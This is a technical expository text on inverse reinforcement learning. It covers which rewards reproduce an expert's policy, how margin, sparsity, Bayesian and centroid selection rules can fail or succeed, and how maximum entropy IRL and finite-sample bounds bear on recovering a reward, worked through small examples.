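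Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that scaling and shaping are the only reward changes guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged without further assumptions about the MDP. The online chapter *Reward Shaping* traces the result that shaping preserves the optimal policy back to Porteus in 1975, and adds that the 1999 proof that no other change is guaranteed to do so relies on an assumption about the transitions. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that an observer may ignore differences in scale and shaping. They warn that many other differences change the optimal policy, though perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached.

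In a single known environment, more changes are safe. Skalse and colleagues describe all the rewards that share a given set of optimal actions, and their result leads to a formula for every reward on states and actions that makes a deterministic expert optimal:

R(s,a) = Ψ(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a)Ψ(s′) − d(s,a).

Here Ψ can assign any value to each state, apart from 0 where the run ends, and d(s,a) is the amount by which an action falls short of the best. d must be 0 for the expert's action and can't be negative for any other. For the zero reward, Ψ and d are both 0. For the 0-or-minus-1 copying reward, Ψ is also 0, but d is 1 for every action the expert doesn't take. A planner is certain to return the expert's policy if and only if d is positive for every action the expert doesn't take. Ψ doesn't affect the choice of action as long as the environment stays the same.

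If the environment changes, it can matter how the observer stored the reward. Suppose a wall goes up between B and G, and a planner in B uses the shaped rewards unchanged from the table. Going right from B still gives a reward of 0, so the planner chooses to push against the wall for ever over any detour. A planner that keeps the shaping formula, and applies it to the square where each move actually ends, gets 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 for every push. Pushing for ever now gives a discounted total of −1, while going down, right and up gives −0.19, so this planner takes the detour to the goal.

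## How the rule for picking one reward alters the policy

The feasible reward set often contains rewards that make the expert's policy the only optimal one, but it always contains others, such as zero everywhere, under which other policies are also optimal. Whether a method reproduces the expert's policy exactly therefore depends on its selection rule, the criterion for picking one reward from the set. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers have no general consensus on this rule and often choose it to suit the later task or by heuristics.

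### Margin and sparsity

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* treats the existence of many rewards that fit the expert's policy as a key difficulty and offers "natural heuristics" for choosing among them. The first favours rewards under which departing from that policy loses a lot of value. In each state, the margin is the expected value of the next state after the expert's action minus that after the best alternative. The value lost by taking the alternative once, called the action gap, is γ times the margin. Ng and Russell look for the reward that maximises the sum of the margins over all states. Doubling every reward doubles every margin, so they also keep each reward between −R_max and R_max.

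The second heuristic favours simple rewards by subtracting λ times the sum of the absolute rewards from the total margin, where the user sets λ to zero or more. This penalty tends to make many rewards exactly zero, while a penalty on squared rewards would mostly shrink them.

Together with the condition that the expert's policy be optimal, the heuristics form a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves efficiently. As before, a₁ is the expert's action in each state. With m_s for the margin in state s and u_s for the absolute reward there, the program is

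maximise Σ m_s − λ Σ u_s

subject to, for every state s and every action a other than a₁,

0 ≤ m_s ≤ [(P_{a₁} − P_a)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R](s),

−u_s ≤ R(s) ≤ u_s ≤ R_max.

Maximising raises m_s to the smallest difference on the right, which is the margin. If λ is above zero, it also lowers u_s to the absolute value of R(s). The zero on the left keeps the expert's policy optimal but allows a margin of exactly zero, which is a tie.

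The program adds up the margin over all states and subtracts a penalty of λ for each unit of absolute reward. Scaling a reward up increases its total margin and its penalty in the same proportion, so if any fitting reward has a total margin larger than its penalty, the best one is as large as R_max allows. The critical value of λ is the highest ratio of total margin to total absolute reward that any fitting reward achieves. Above it, every nonzero fitting reward has a penalty larger than its margin, so the program returns zero reward in every state, and every policy is optimal.

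Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for a λ at which the zero reward becomes a solution, and suggest setting λ just below this value to get the simplest reward that still carries information. Their code finds the value by bisection. It solves the program with λ at the midpoint of a range, keeps the lower half if the objective is zero and the upper half otherwise, and repeats until the range is narrow. R_max does not need this tuning because, according to Zhu and colleagues, it affects the size of the nonzero rewards but not which states have them.

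### Two corridors

A world with two separate corridors, one of three cells and one of two, is small enough to solve by hand. The agent can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it in place. The expert always moves right, so it reaches the last cell of its corridor and stays there. The discount factor γ is 0.5, and rewards lie between −1 and 1.

In the long corridor the expert's values are V₃ = 2R₃, V₂ = R₂ + R₃ and V₁ = R₁ + ½R₂ + ½R₃. The margins are V₂ − V₁ in cell 1, V₃ − V₁ in cell 2 and V₃ − V₂ in cell 3, which add up to 2V₃ − 2V₁. The long corridor's part of the objective is therefore

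3R₃ − R₂ − 2R₁ − λ(|R₁| + |R₂| + |R₃|).

In the short corridor, V₂ = 2R₂ and V₁ = R₁ + R₂, and the margin is V₂ − V₁ in both cells. Its part of the objective is

2R₂ − 2R₁ − λ(|R₁| + |R₂|).

No term contains two rewards, so one can choose the best value for each separately and then check that the expert's policy is still optimal. It is in every case here. A reward in the last cell of the long corridor adds 3 units of margin, so it stays at 1 as long as λ is below 3. A reward in the last cell of the short corridor adds only 2. The table gives the solution for each range of λ, and its last column assumes that the retrained agent breaks ties at random.

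| λ | Long corridor: R₁, R₂, R₃ | Short corridor: R₁, R₂ | Cells sure to match | Average match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | −1, −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 5 of 5 | 5 |
| 1 to 2 | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 1 | 5 of 5 | 5 |
| 2 to 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 3 of 5 | 4 |
| above 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 of 5 | 2.5 |

At λ = 2.5, the long corridor keeps its goal reward and the short one gets zero reward everywhere. The retrained agent is certain to match the expert in the three cells of the long corridor, and on average it matches the expert in one of the other two. The program had the expert's complete policy and the exact transitions, so the mismatch doesn't come from faulty data. At the boundaries between ranges of λ, several rewards are equally good under the program's objective, and which one it returns depends on the solver.

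The short corridor loses its reward because its goal influences fewer cells. In a corridor of n cells, the margins add up to 2(Vₙ − V₁), so the goal keeps its reward until λ reaches 2(1 − γⁿ⁻¹)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.5, this threshold is 2 for two cells and 3 for three, and it never exceeds 4. Corridor length matters much more when the agent looks further ahead. With γ = 0.9, a ten-cell corridor keeps its reward until λ is about 12.3, but a two-cell corridor still loses it at 2.

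Walls that cut a space into small rooms therefore make this kind of loss more likely. At λ = 2.5 and γ = 0.5, the retrained agent matches the expert in all six cells of an open corridor with a reward at its right-hand end. If walls divide the corridor into three rooms of two cells, and the expert goes right in each, the program returns a reward of zero everywhere and the agent matches the expert in three cells on average. A door that the expert uses would help, because a reward beyond it would also give some margin to the cells on the near side.

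Tuning λ to the new layout would restore the match with the expert's policy in the three equal rooms, since any value below 2 works. It doesn't do so for rooms of unequal size. For the original two corridors, the critical value is 3, and setting λ just below it, as advised, leaves the short corridor with no reward. A smaller λ, or a separate λ for each closed room, restores the match.

### Ties without a penalty

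Setting λ to zero doesn't rule out ties. The first heuristic maximises a sum, and a large margin in one state can make up for none at all in another. Suppose a town has a café, a library and a car park. At one crossroads the agent chooses between the café and the library, and at two others between the library and the car park. It then stays wherever it arrives. The expert always prefers the café to the library and the library to the car park. With γ = 0.5, staying somewhere for ever is worth twice its reward, so the total margin is

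2(R_café − R_library) + 4(R_library − R_car park) = 2R_café + 2R_library − 4R_car park.

If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the total is largest, at 8, when the café and the library both have a reward of 1 and the car park has −1. But the café and the library then tie, so an agent that breaks ties at random goes to the library half the time. Rewards of 1 for the café, 0 for the library and −1 for the car park would reproduce all three of the expert's choices, but give a total of only 6.

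Raising the limit on the rewards doesn't help, because the rewards for the café and the library both rise to the new limit. Adding a penalty doesn't help either, because as λ increases, both rewards drop to zero at λ = 2, and a solver might return different values for them only at exactly that point. The expert's preference for the café is easy to represent, but the rule discards it because more junctions involve the car park.

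### Tests on larger grids

Zhu and colleagues tested the same program on a larger, 16×16 grid and matched the expert in 94% of squares. Each move had a 10% chance of being random. They set λ to 2 and R_max to 100, and solved the program in 1.65 seconds.

The explanation that the mismatches are ties, or differences too small for the solver to resolve, is an inference from the program's constraints. Zhu and colleagues map the mismatched squares but don't report the action gaps there. Computing them for those 15 or so squares would settle the question. If the gaps are zero, the selection rule causes the mismatches, as at the crossroads, and more demonstrations wouldn't help. The test also used only one grid and one value of λ, so it doesn't show how quickly agreement falls as λ rises.

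In Zhu and colleagues' second experiment, an agent chased a reward around a 48×48 grid, and each time it reached the reward, another appeared in a random square. No fixed reward could explain the whole recording, so they split it at the 48 points where the reward moved and solved a separate program for each piece, with constraints only on the squares visited. The highest inferred reward was always in the right square, but the predicted action matched the expert's only 94% of the time over 2,022 steps, the same figure as in the first experiment. This is unsurprising on an open grid, because when the reward lies diagonally ahead, two moves are equally good or nearly so, and knowing the reward's exact position doesn't reveal which one the expert will take.

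### Requiring a margin in every state

A tie occurs when a reward lies on a part of the feasible set's boundary where one of the optimality inequalities becomes an equality. Solutions of linear programs lie on boundaries. Some boundaries, such as the limit on reward size, don't cause ties, but nothing in Ng and Russell's program keeps the solution away from those that do.

Komanduru and Honorio change the program to exclude the zero reward and any reward with a tie. They look for the reward with the smallest sum of absolute values for which every margin is at least 1. The number 1 is arbitrary, because any reward with positive margins can be scaled up until they all reach it. Their rule gives −0.5, 0 and 1 in the long corridor and, for example, 0 and 1 in the short one, so the policy matches the expert's in all five cells. In the town it gives 0.5 for the café, 0 for the library and −0.5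 for the car park, which reproduces every choice the expert makes. The reward is still sparse, but reproducing the policy now takes priority over sparsity.

Komanduru and Honorio compared the two programs on small random problems, with five states and five actions or seven of each, where the programs estimated the transitions from samples. They counted a success when the expert's policy was optimal under the inferred reward and the true transitions. With enough samples, their program succeeded on almost all of the 30 problems of each size, while Ng and Russell's succeeded on far fewer. This is probably because a small error in the transitions can turn a zero margin negative, while a margin of 1 can absorb some error. Their test counts ties as successes, so it doesn't directly measure how often a new agent would choose the expert's action.

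This stricter rule has no solution if no reward can make the expert's policy the only optimal one, as with the expert that stays in whichever of two rooms it is in. The failure is at least visible, whereas Ng and Russell's program would in that case return a reward that makes every policy optimal. When constraints conflict, a common remedy is to let the program break some of them for a penalty. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of such formulations, presents inverse reinforcement learning as a maximum-margin program and adds a slack variable for each state and action to measure the shortfall. With slack, an inferred reward may make another action strictly better than the expert's, and then even favourable tie-breaking can't restore the policy.

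Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, make the more general criticism that the feasible set contains degenerate or sparse rewards that cannot separate the demonstrated behaviour from worse behaviour. A solver may return one of these rewards depending on its objective or how it breaks ties. Their geometry also suggests a remedy, which is to choose a reward from the relative interior of the set, away from its edges. The optimal occupancy measures under such a reward form the smallest possible face that contains the expert's, so the reward leaves as few rival optimal policies as any reward can.

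### Averaging over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir computed a probability distribution over rewards instead of looking for a single best one. The observer starts with a prior probability for each reward and updates it using the expert's recorded actions. In the usual version of this model, the probability that the expert takes action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ*(s,a)), so better actions are more likely, and a larger β means a more reliable expert. Ramachandran and Amir reported a strong improvement over earlier methods based on heuristics.

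A planner still needs one reward, and the common choice is the posterior mean, the average of all rewards weighted by their probability after the update. This choice is well justified because a policy's value is linear in the reward. Lazzati and Metelli show that, as a result, the policy that is optimal for the weighted average reward has the smallest average loss over the weighted set of rewards.

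Planning with the posterior mean reward minimises average loss, but the resulting policy need not be the expert's. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with five states in a row and a discount factor of 0.9. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, and the other always returns to the first state. The true rewards are 0.1 in the first state, 1 in the last and 0 in between, so the expert always takes the first action. The observer sees the expert's action in every state and estimates only the two nonzero rewards, each between 0 and 1. Even with a prior centred on the true values, the posterior mean lies outside the set of rewards that make the expert's policy optimal, and a planner that uses it chooses the return action in the first state. With a uniform prior, the planner also chooses it in the second state, so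 it matches the expert in only three of the five states.

Ng and Russell's condition is a set of linear inequalities, so any average of rewards that satisfy it also satisfies it. The posterior mean can leave the feasible set only because the model gives some weight to rewards under which the expert's policy is not optimal, and in this example most rewards are of that kind. If a move off either end of the row leaves the agent in place, the expert's policy is optimal only when the first reward is at most about 0.26 times the last, which is true of about 13% of the allowed pairs. The other 87% pull the mean out of the feasible set. A larger β would reduce their weight and eventually bring the mean back inside.

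If the expert sometimes makes mistakes, a method that replaces an unlikely-looking action may do better than the expert. But the rule for picking one reward is clearly wrong if the aim is to reproduce exactly an expert known to be optimal.

Choi and Kim recommend using the single most probable reward instead (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate). In the five-state example, it gives the expert's policy under both priors. They also compared the two estimates on grids of 24×24 and 32×32 squares, with ten recorded runs of 50 steps. With the correct prior, the MAP reward led to a smaller loss of value in all four settings where they could compute both estimates, and with a uniform prior it did so in three of four.

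In the same experiment, a reward's distance from the true reward was a poor predictor of how much value its policy lost. On the 24×24 grid with 36 reward weights and the correct prior, the posterior mean was 0.86 from the true weights and the MAP estimate 0.83, but their policies lost 2.21 and 0.16 in value. Maximum margin planning, a later method built on the margin idea, was 0.85 away and lost 10.74, which Choi and Kim attribute to the small amount of data. A maximum entropy method was furthest away, at 6.05, but lost only 0.33. Some of that distance may come from the scale of the weights, which doesn't affect the optimal policy.

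Lazzati and Metelli avoid the problem of contradictory rewards by averaging only over the feasible set. This set is unbounded, so they first have to restrict it. They prove that under the obvious restriction, to rewards between −1 and 1, a reward drawn at random can be more likely to make one policy optimal than another. The two-room example shows an extreme case. With random rewards on the rooms, heading for room 1 and heading for room 2 are each optimal half the time, while staying put is optimal only if the rewards are exactly equal, which has probability zero. Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the values and action gaps that a reward produces, and show that each deterministic policy is then optimal for an equal share of the rewards.

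The centroid, or average, of the resulting set of rewards can be rescaled to give 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action in each state the expert visits. This is the copying reward again, now derived in a principled way, so in a task that never ends the retrained policy matches the expert exactly in those states. In the two corridors, an observer who knows the whole policy gets all five cells right without having to set λ.

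A finite amount of data can also give the exact centroid, because a single visit to a state reveals a deterministic expert's action there. If the expert passes through 20 states, and each run has a probability of at least 0.1 of reaching each of them, then by Lazzati and Metelli's bound 60 sufficiently long runs give a 95% chance of the exact centroid. In states missing from the recordings, their algorithm gives every action a reward of 1/A, where A is the number of actions. This is less than the agent can earn by copying the expert, so with deterministic moves it takes the shortest way back to a state the expert visited, although the expert might have acted differently.

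### The case for simple rewards

As critics point out, the margin and sparsity heuristics can fail to recover a policy the observer already knows. But some rule is unavoidable because the expert's behaviour is consistent with more than one reward, and the alternatives also involve choices. Choi and Kim prove that several earlier methods, including Ng and Russell's algorithm for recorded trajectories, amount to MAP estimation with a particular prior and likelihood, so choosing a heuristic means implicitly choosing a prior. The centroid depends on how the feasible set is bounded, and Lazzati and Metelli note that bounds which treat all policies equally in one environment may not do so in another. The Gradient recounts that Ng and Russell expected other heuristics might also be useful.

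Sparse rewards are also much easier to interpret. In the long corridor, an engineer can see from rewards of 0, 0 and 1 that the expert wants to reach the last cell. The centroid for a 16×16 grid with five actions has 1,280 entries, from which the engineer can learn only what the expert did in each square. This limits how well the centroid transfers to new settings. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the direction of every move on a 10×10 grid, an agent trained on the centroid mostly tried to repeat the expert's recorded actions, although these now led the opposite way. An agent with a sparse reward at the goal would have chosen the opposite actions and reached it.

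A method can produce a readable reward and still preserve the policy if it requires the reward to preserve the policy and prefers simpler rewards among those that do. Komanduru and Honorio's program does this. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) takes the same approach to rewards written by an engineer. It balances sparseness against how much guidance the reward gives a learner, while guaranteeing that an optimal policy under the reward belongs to a chosen set.

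Choosing the simplest reward doesn't affect the policy if every candidate reward leads to the same one. Shehab and colleagues study rewards that can change over time and look for the one with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the final step and keeps the same reward for as long as that reward can explain the expert's behaviour. They assume a soft-optimal expert, which maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. Each reward then has only one optimal policy in the states the agent can reach, so an agent retrained on the simplest fitting reward behaves the same as one retrained on any other fitting reward.

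## Experts who act with some randomness

No reward makes a randomising expert's policy the only optimal one for a planner that maximises only reward. Maximum entropy IRL avoids this by assuming that the expert values randomness as well as reward, which gives each reward exactly one optimal policy. For any expert who gives every action a nonzero probability, there is a reward whose optimal policy is exactly the expert's.

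### A bonus for randomness

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For action probabilities p_a, it is H = −Σ p_a log p_a, which is 0 if one action is certain and log k if k actions are equally likely. At every step, a soft-optimal expert collects its reward plus β times the entropy of its action probabilities. A larger β here means a more random expert, but in the previous section's Bayesian model it meant a more reliable one.

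Suppose that in some state action a leads to a total of Q_a. The expert chooses the probabilities p_a that maximise Σ p_a Q_a + βH. To solve this, let V = β log Σ exp(Q_a/β) and π_a = exp((Q_a − V)/β). The π_a add up to 1, and Q_a = V + β log π_a. Substituting this for Q_a gives

Σ p_a Q_a + βH = V − β Σ p_a log(p_a/π_a).

The last sum is a KL divergence, which is zero if p equals π and positive otherwise. So π is the only best choice, and V is the value it achieves. Over many steps, the same argument applies in each state:

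Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a)V(s′),

V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/β),

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β).

These equations resemble the one for Q*, with a smooth function in place of the maximum. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the equations have a single solution, which a planner can find by applying them repeatedly until the values converge.

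In the four-square grid, with a reward of 1 for entering G, "up" and "right" from A have equal soft values, so a soft-optimal agent takes them equally often. With γ = 0.9 and β = 0.05, it goes up 36% of the time, right 36%, down 14% and left 14%. This policy is unique, so the order in which a program lists the actions no longer matters. But the policy doesn't match an expert who always goes up, or one who goes up 70% of the time. Reproducing either expert's policy takes a different reward.

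If β is too large in a task that ends at the goal, the agent tends to avoid the goal, because reaching it stops the bonuses. With β = 0.1, wandering for ever can earn up to 1.39 in bonuses, more than the goal is worth. The agent then enters the goal from B only 8% of the time, less often than if it chose among the four actions at random.

The bonus also reflects later choices. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of two roads out of a town, one of which forks further on, so that three equally good routes lead to the destination. The paper's model gives each route a probability of one third. A model based on ordinary action values, like the Bayesian one, splits the drivers evenly at the first junction and again at the fork, so the routes get probabilities of a half, a quarter and a quarter. In the soft version, the fork adds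 β log 2 to the value of the road that leads to it, which makes drivers twice as likely to take that road as the other.

### Fitting a reward to recorded runs

Many different policies produce the same average miles of motorway and number of left turns per trip, so knowing these averages is not enough to identify the expert's policy. Ziebart and colleagues chose the policy with the highest entropy, on the principle that a model should not favour some routes over others more than the averages require. When transitions are deterministic, the probability of a route is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, where the reward is a weighted sum of the features.

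To find the weights, the method starts from a guess, computes the soft-optimal policy, and compares the policy's feature totals with those in the recordings. It raises the weight of any feature the policy collects too little of, lowers the weight of any it collects too much of, and repeats until the totals agree. Gleave and Toyer show that, with enough data, each adjustment is also a step towards the weights that make the recorded actions most probable, so matching the totals is equivalent to maximising the likelihood.

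The 2008 test used over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. The reward had 22 features, such as road type, speed and the sharpness of turns. For each of 7,403 trips it hadn't seen, the method predicted the most probable route between the given start and destination.

| Method | Average distance shared with the driver's route | Trips with at least 90% of the distance shared |
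| --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Ordinary action values | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

Maximum entropy did best, but its predicted route nearly matched the driver's full route in only about half the trips. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable. If drivers vary their routes between the same two places, no single prediction can match them all, even if the model's probabilities are exactly right. The average log probability of the drivers' own routes is a fairer measure of a random policy. Maximum entropy scored −6.85 on this measure, against −7.91 for the model based on ordinary action values.

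The 2008 method handles random transitions only approximately. It weights each run by the probability of its transitions multiplied by the exponential of its reward, and Gleave and Toyer warn that this makes the modelled agent seek risks. Suppose a safe road gives a reward of 1, and a shortcut gives 4 or −10 with equal probability, for an average of −3. With β = 1, a soft-optimal agent takes the shortcut 2% of the time. Under the 2008 formula, the shortcut's lucky outcome has a weight of ½e⁴, or about 27, and the safe road's weight is e, or about 2.7, so the agent takes the shortcut 91% of the time. A method that uses this formula would misinterpret a cautious expert's choices.

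*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) gives a version suited to information that arrives step by step. Causal entropy measures the randomness in the agent's choices, given what it knows when it makes them, and excludes randomness in the transitions. The three equations for Q, V and π describe this later version. The two versions agree when transitions are deterministic.

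### Reproducing any random policy

Suppose an observer knows the expert's policy π, and π gives every action in every state a positive probability. Take the reward

R(s,a) = β log π(a|s).

If V is zero in every state, then Q(s,a) = β log π(a|s), and the second equation gives V(s) = β log Σ π(a|s) = β log 1 = 0, as assumed. The soft-optimal policy is exp(β log π(a|s)/β), which equals π. With β = 1, if an expert chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the rewards for those actions are −0.36 and −1.20. Equal rewards for rock, paper and scissors make playing each a third of the time the only soft-optimal policy, whereas no reward could make it the only optimal policy for an ordinary planner.

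So exact reproduction is always possible in principle for experts of this kind, with any number of states and any obstacles or random transitions. Rawat and Rust call this reward the "trivial estimator", because the observer only has to estimate the policy and take its logarithm. Like the copying reward for deterministic experts, it amounts to behavioural cloning followed by planning. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* confirms the link for finite data. It proves that an IRL method free to choose any reward of the form β log p, with p from some class of policies, solves the same problem as fitting a policy from that class directly by maximum likelihood.

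The planner must also use the same β that the observer used to compute the reward. With half that β, an agent would choose the action the expert chooses 70% of the time 84% of the time instead. A planner with no bonus can even prefer the action that the expert takes less often. Suppose an expert turns left at a junction 60% of the time and then picks one of three lanes at random, while the right turn leads to a single road. With γ = 0.9, the rewards for turning left and taking a lane add up to −1.50, and the reward for turning right is −0.92, so a planner with no bonus always turns right.

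An agent with exactly the expert's probabilities will still sometimes choose differently from the expert. If both choose independently between two actions with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, they agree 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the time. Whether this counts as a failure depends on where the randomness comes from. Rawat and Rust explain that economists who study sequential choices use the same equations but assume that a person always takes the best action, given circumstances that the observer can't see. If the effects of those circumstances on the reward follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution, the choices look exactly like those of a soft-optimal expert. For example, a driver who turns right only when it rains has a deterministic policy. If the observer can't see the rain, an agent that turns right equally often, but at random, reproduces only the part of that policy that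 the observer can see.

### Which rewards remain possible

The reward β log π is usually not the expert's true reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), proved that the rewards with π as their soft-optimal policy are exactly those of the form

R(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a)v(s′),

where v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives one reward, and v is then the value of each state under it. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves one unknown per state.

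The earlier formula for a deterministic expert had the same two terms in a function of the state, and a shortfall d(s,a) that could be any positive number for actions the expert doesn't take. Here −β log π(a|s) replaces d. A random expert therefore reveals more about its reward than a deterministic one, because how often it takes each inferior action shows how much worse that action is. This only works if the observer knows β, since doubling both β and every reward leaves the policy unchanged.

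All these rewards produce the expert's policy under the original conditions, but they produce different policies if the conditions change. In the example with two rooms, suppose the true reward is 1 in room 2 and 0 in room 1, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. Both rooms offer the same choice of where to be next, so their values differ only by the reward of 1. The soft values of the two choices differ by γ times this, or 0.9, so the expert chooses room 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.9)), or 71%. If the expert cared less about the future, this percentage would be lower.

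The reward log π gives no such prediction. Under it, every state has a value of zero for any discount factor and any transitions, so the soft-optimal policy stays the same when they change.

Another way to choose among the rewards is to take the one with the lowest average square over the states and actions that the expert visits, as Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) do in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*. In the two-room example, this reward is 0.45 higher for being in room 2 than in room 1, and 0.50 higher for choosing room 2 as the next room. The table gives the probability of choosing room 2 under each reward.

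| Reward | γ = 0.9 (as observed) | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 71% | 62% | 50% |
| Smallest average square | 71% | 67% | 62% |
| log π | 71% | 71% | 71% |

An observer who also sees an expert with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.5 can therefore rule out both false rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that two such experts with different discount factors or transitions determine the reward up to an added constant if no other change of the form v(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a)v(s′) is possible in both settings. The constant doesn't affect the policy. In the two rooms, any two different discount factors meet this condition.

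Two nearly identical settings satisfy the condition in theory but help little in practice. Cao and colleagues note that the equations for the reward can then magnify small errors in the estimated policies. If the second expert's discount factor were 0.89, it would choose room 2 only 0.2 percentage points less often than the first. The observer would need nearly 100,000 choices from each expert for this difference to equal its standard error.

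Knowing something about the form of the reward can replace the second expert. If the reward depends only on the room, then the log odds of choosing room 2, 0.9, must equal γ times the difference in reward between the rooms, so the difference is 1. Cao and colleagues give the general condition for this to work and show that some policies have no reward of this form. For example, an expert who stays in its current room 71% of the time appears to prefer room 1 when in room 1 and room 2 when in room 2. No reward that depends only on the room makes this policy soft-optimal, but a reward for staying does.

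Every reward in the set gives the same policy, so any of them can be used to copy the expert in the same environment. This works even if the expert isn't soft-optimal, because, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out, the soft-optimal model can account for any policy that gives every action some probability. If the expert chose its actions in some other way, the inferred reward still reproduces its policy but may not be what the expert was pursuing.

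### Deterministic experts as a limit

A soft-optimal policy gives every action a nonzero probability, so it can approximate a deterministic expert as closely as desired but never exactly. With two actions, the policy chooses the expert's action 99% of the time if that action's soft value is higher by β log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6β. An agent that makes 100 such choices has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of matching the expert every time.

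| Probability of the expert's action | Gap in soft value | Chance of matching all 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 4.6β | 0.37 |
| 99.9% | 6.9β | 0.90 |
| 99.99% | 9.2β | 0.99 |

Increasing the gap by only 2.3β makes mistakes ten times rarer, so long runs are less of an obstacle than they appear from the first row. An engineer who knows the expert's actions can create any gap by scaling up the copying reward. If the task never ends and every state has the same number of actions, a reward of c for the expert's action and 0 for the others gives every state the same soft value, so the gap is exactly c in every state.

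Reducing β has the same effect as scaling up the reward, because only the ratio between them affects the policy. As β approaches zero, the soft-optimal policy approaches an ordinary optimal policy that still chooses randomly between tied actions. In the open three-by-three grid with no discounting, a soft-optimal agent that keeps to the shortest paths takes each of the six equally often, however small β is. So lowering β doesn't help a planner with the true reward reproduce an expert who always takes the same path.

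If the observer knows that the expert is deterministic, a simpler remedy is for the new agent to take the most probable action in each state instead of drawing one at random. The agent then reproduces the expert's policy exactly, as long as the expert's action is the most probable one in every state, even if its probability is well below 99%.

Deterministic experts are also a problem for methods that fit the reward by maximum likelihood. Suppose some candidate reward makes the expert's policy the only optimal one. Scaling up this reward can bring the probability of the recorded actions arbitrarily close to 1, but never to 1, so no finite reward fits best. These methods therefore need a limit or penalty on the size of the weights, which keeps the learned policy slightly random.

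### What a finite recording can give

In practice the observer has to estimate the policy from a finite number of runs. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (May 2026), contains the strongest result so far on how quickly the error falls as runs are added. They measure the error by the KL divergence between the expert's distribution of whole runs and the learner's. They prove that the gap between this divergence and the lowest that any candidate reward can achieve shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded runs. Earlier bounds for IRL shrank only as 1/√n, so reducing the bound tenfold took a hundred times as many runs, compared with ten times as many under the new result.

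The proof makes several assumptions:

- The runs are independent and have a fixed length, and the method can plan with the true transitions.
- The reward is a weighted sum of d known, bounded features, and the weights have a size limit.
- β is above zero and fixed.
- Different weights always lead to different behaviour. If they don't, the analysis still works after one treats weights with the same behaviour as equivalent.
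- The number of runs is large enough. The number required grows as β shrinks, so the guarantee is weakest for nearly deterministic experts.

The expert does not have to visit every state, though some earlier results on recovering the weights required this. The state and action spaces may also be infinite.

If transitions are deterministic and some candidate reward fits the expert perfectly, the average divergence is about d/(2n) for d features and n runs, by standard large-sample theory. With 20 features and 1,000 runs, that is 0.01. By a standard inequality, the total variation between the two distributions of runs is then at most about 0.07. This bound is proportional to the square root of the divergence, so it falls only as 1/√n, like the standard error of an estimated probability.

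The paper also gives a lower bound on the error in the weights. Whatever method the observer uses, there are experts for whom the squared error is at least a constant times βd/n with a probability of at least one half. This holds even if the observer already knows the weights to within a small margin. When transitions are deterministic and the reward fits perfectly, the lower bound matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors, so no algorithm could do much better. When transitions are random, the two bounds can differ, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any practical algorithm achieves the best possible accuracy.

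More data reduces only the divergence in excess of the best candidate's. If the candidates reward only entering G, they all value "up" and "right" from A equally. For an expert who goes up 70% of the time, the divergence for that choice never falls below 0.08, even with a million runs. Adding a feature for visiting B would let the reward favour "up". The limit on the weights can also keep the divergence above zero. If it caps the gap in soft value at 4.6β, the divergence over 100 steps can't fall below 1.0 for a deterministic expert with two actions.

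Behavioural cloning achieves the same 1/n rate when its class of policies contains the expert's and is as simple as IRL's class of rewards. IRL's advantage is that a few reward features may describe an expert whose policy is complicated. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recommend cloning when the policy is simpler than the reward.

Belomestny and colleagues analyse a two-step method that uses a single long recording instead of many separate runs. The observer first estimates the expert's policy by maximum likelihood with a penalty for complexity, then chooses the reward with the smallest mean square among those consistent with the estimate. If the candidate policies include the expert's, both the divergence per step between the estimated and true policies and the squared error in the reward fall roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of recorded steps. The reward error is measured against the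 reward that the second step would choose given the expert's exact policy. The expert's true reward may be different, so the estimate need not converge to it.

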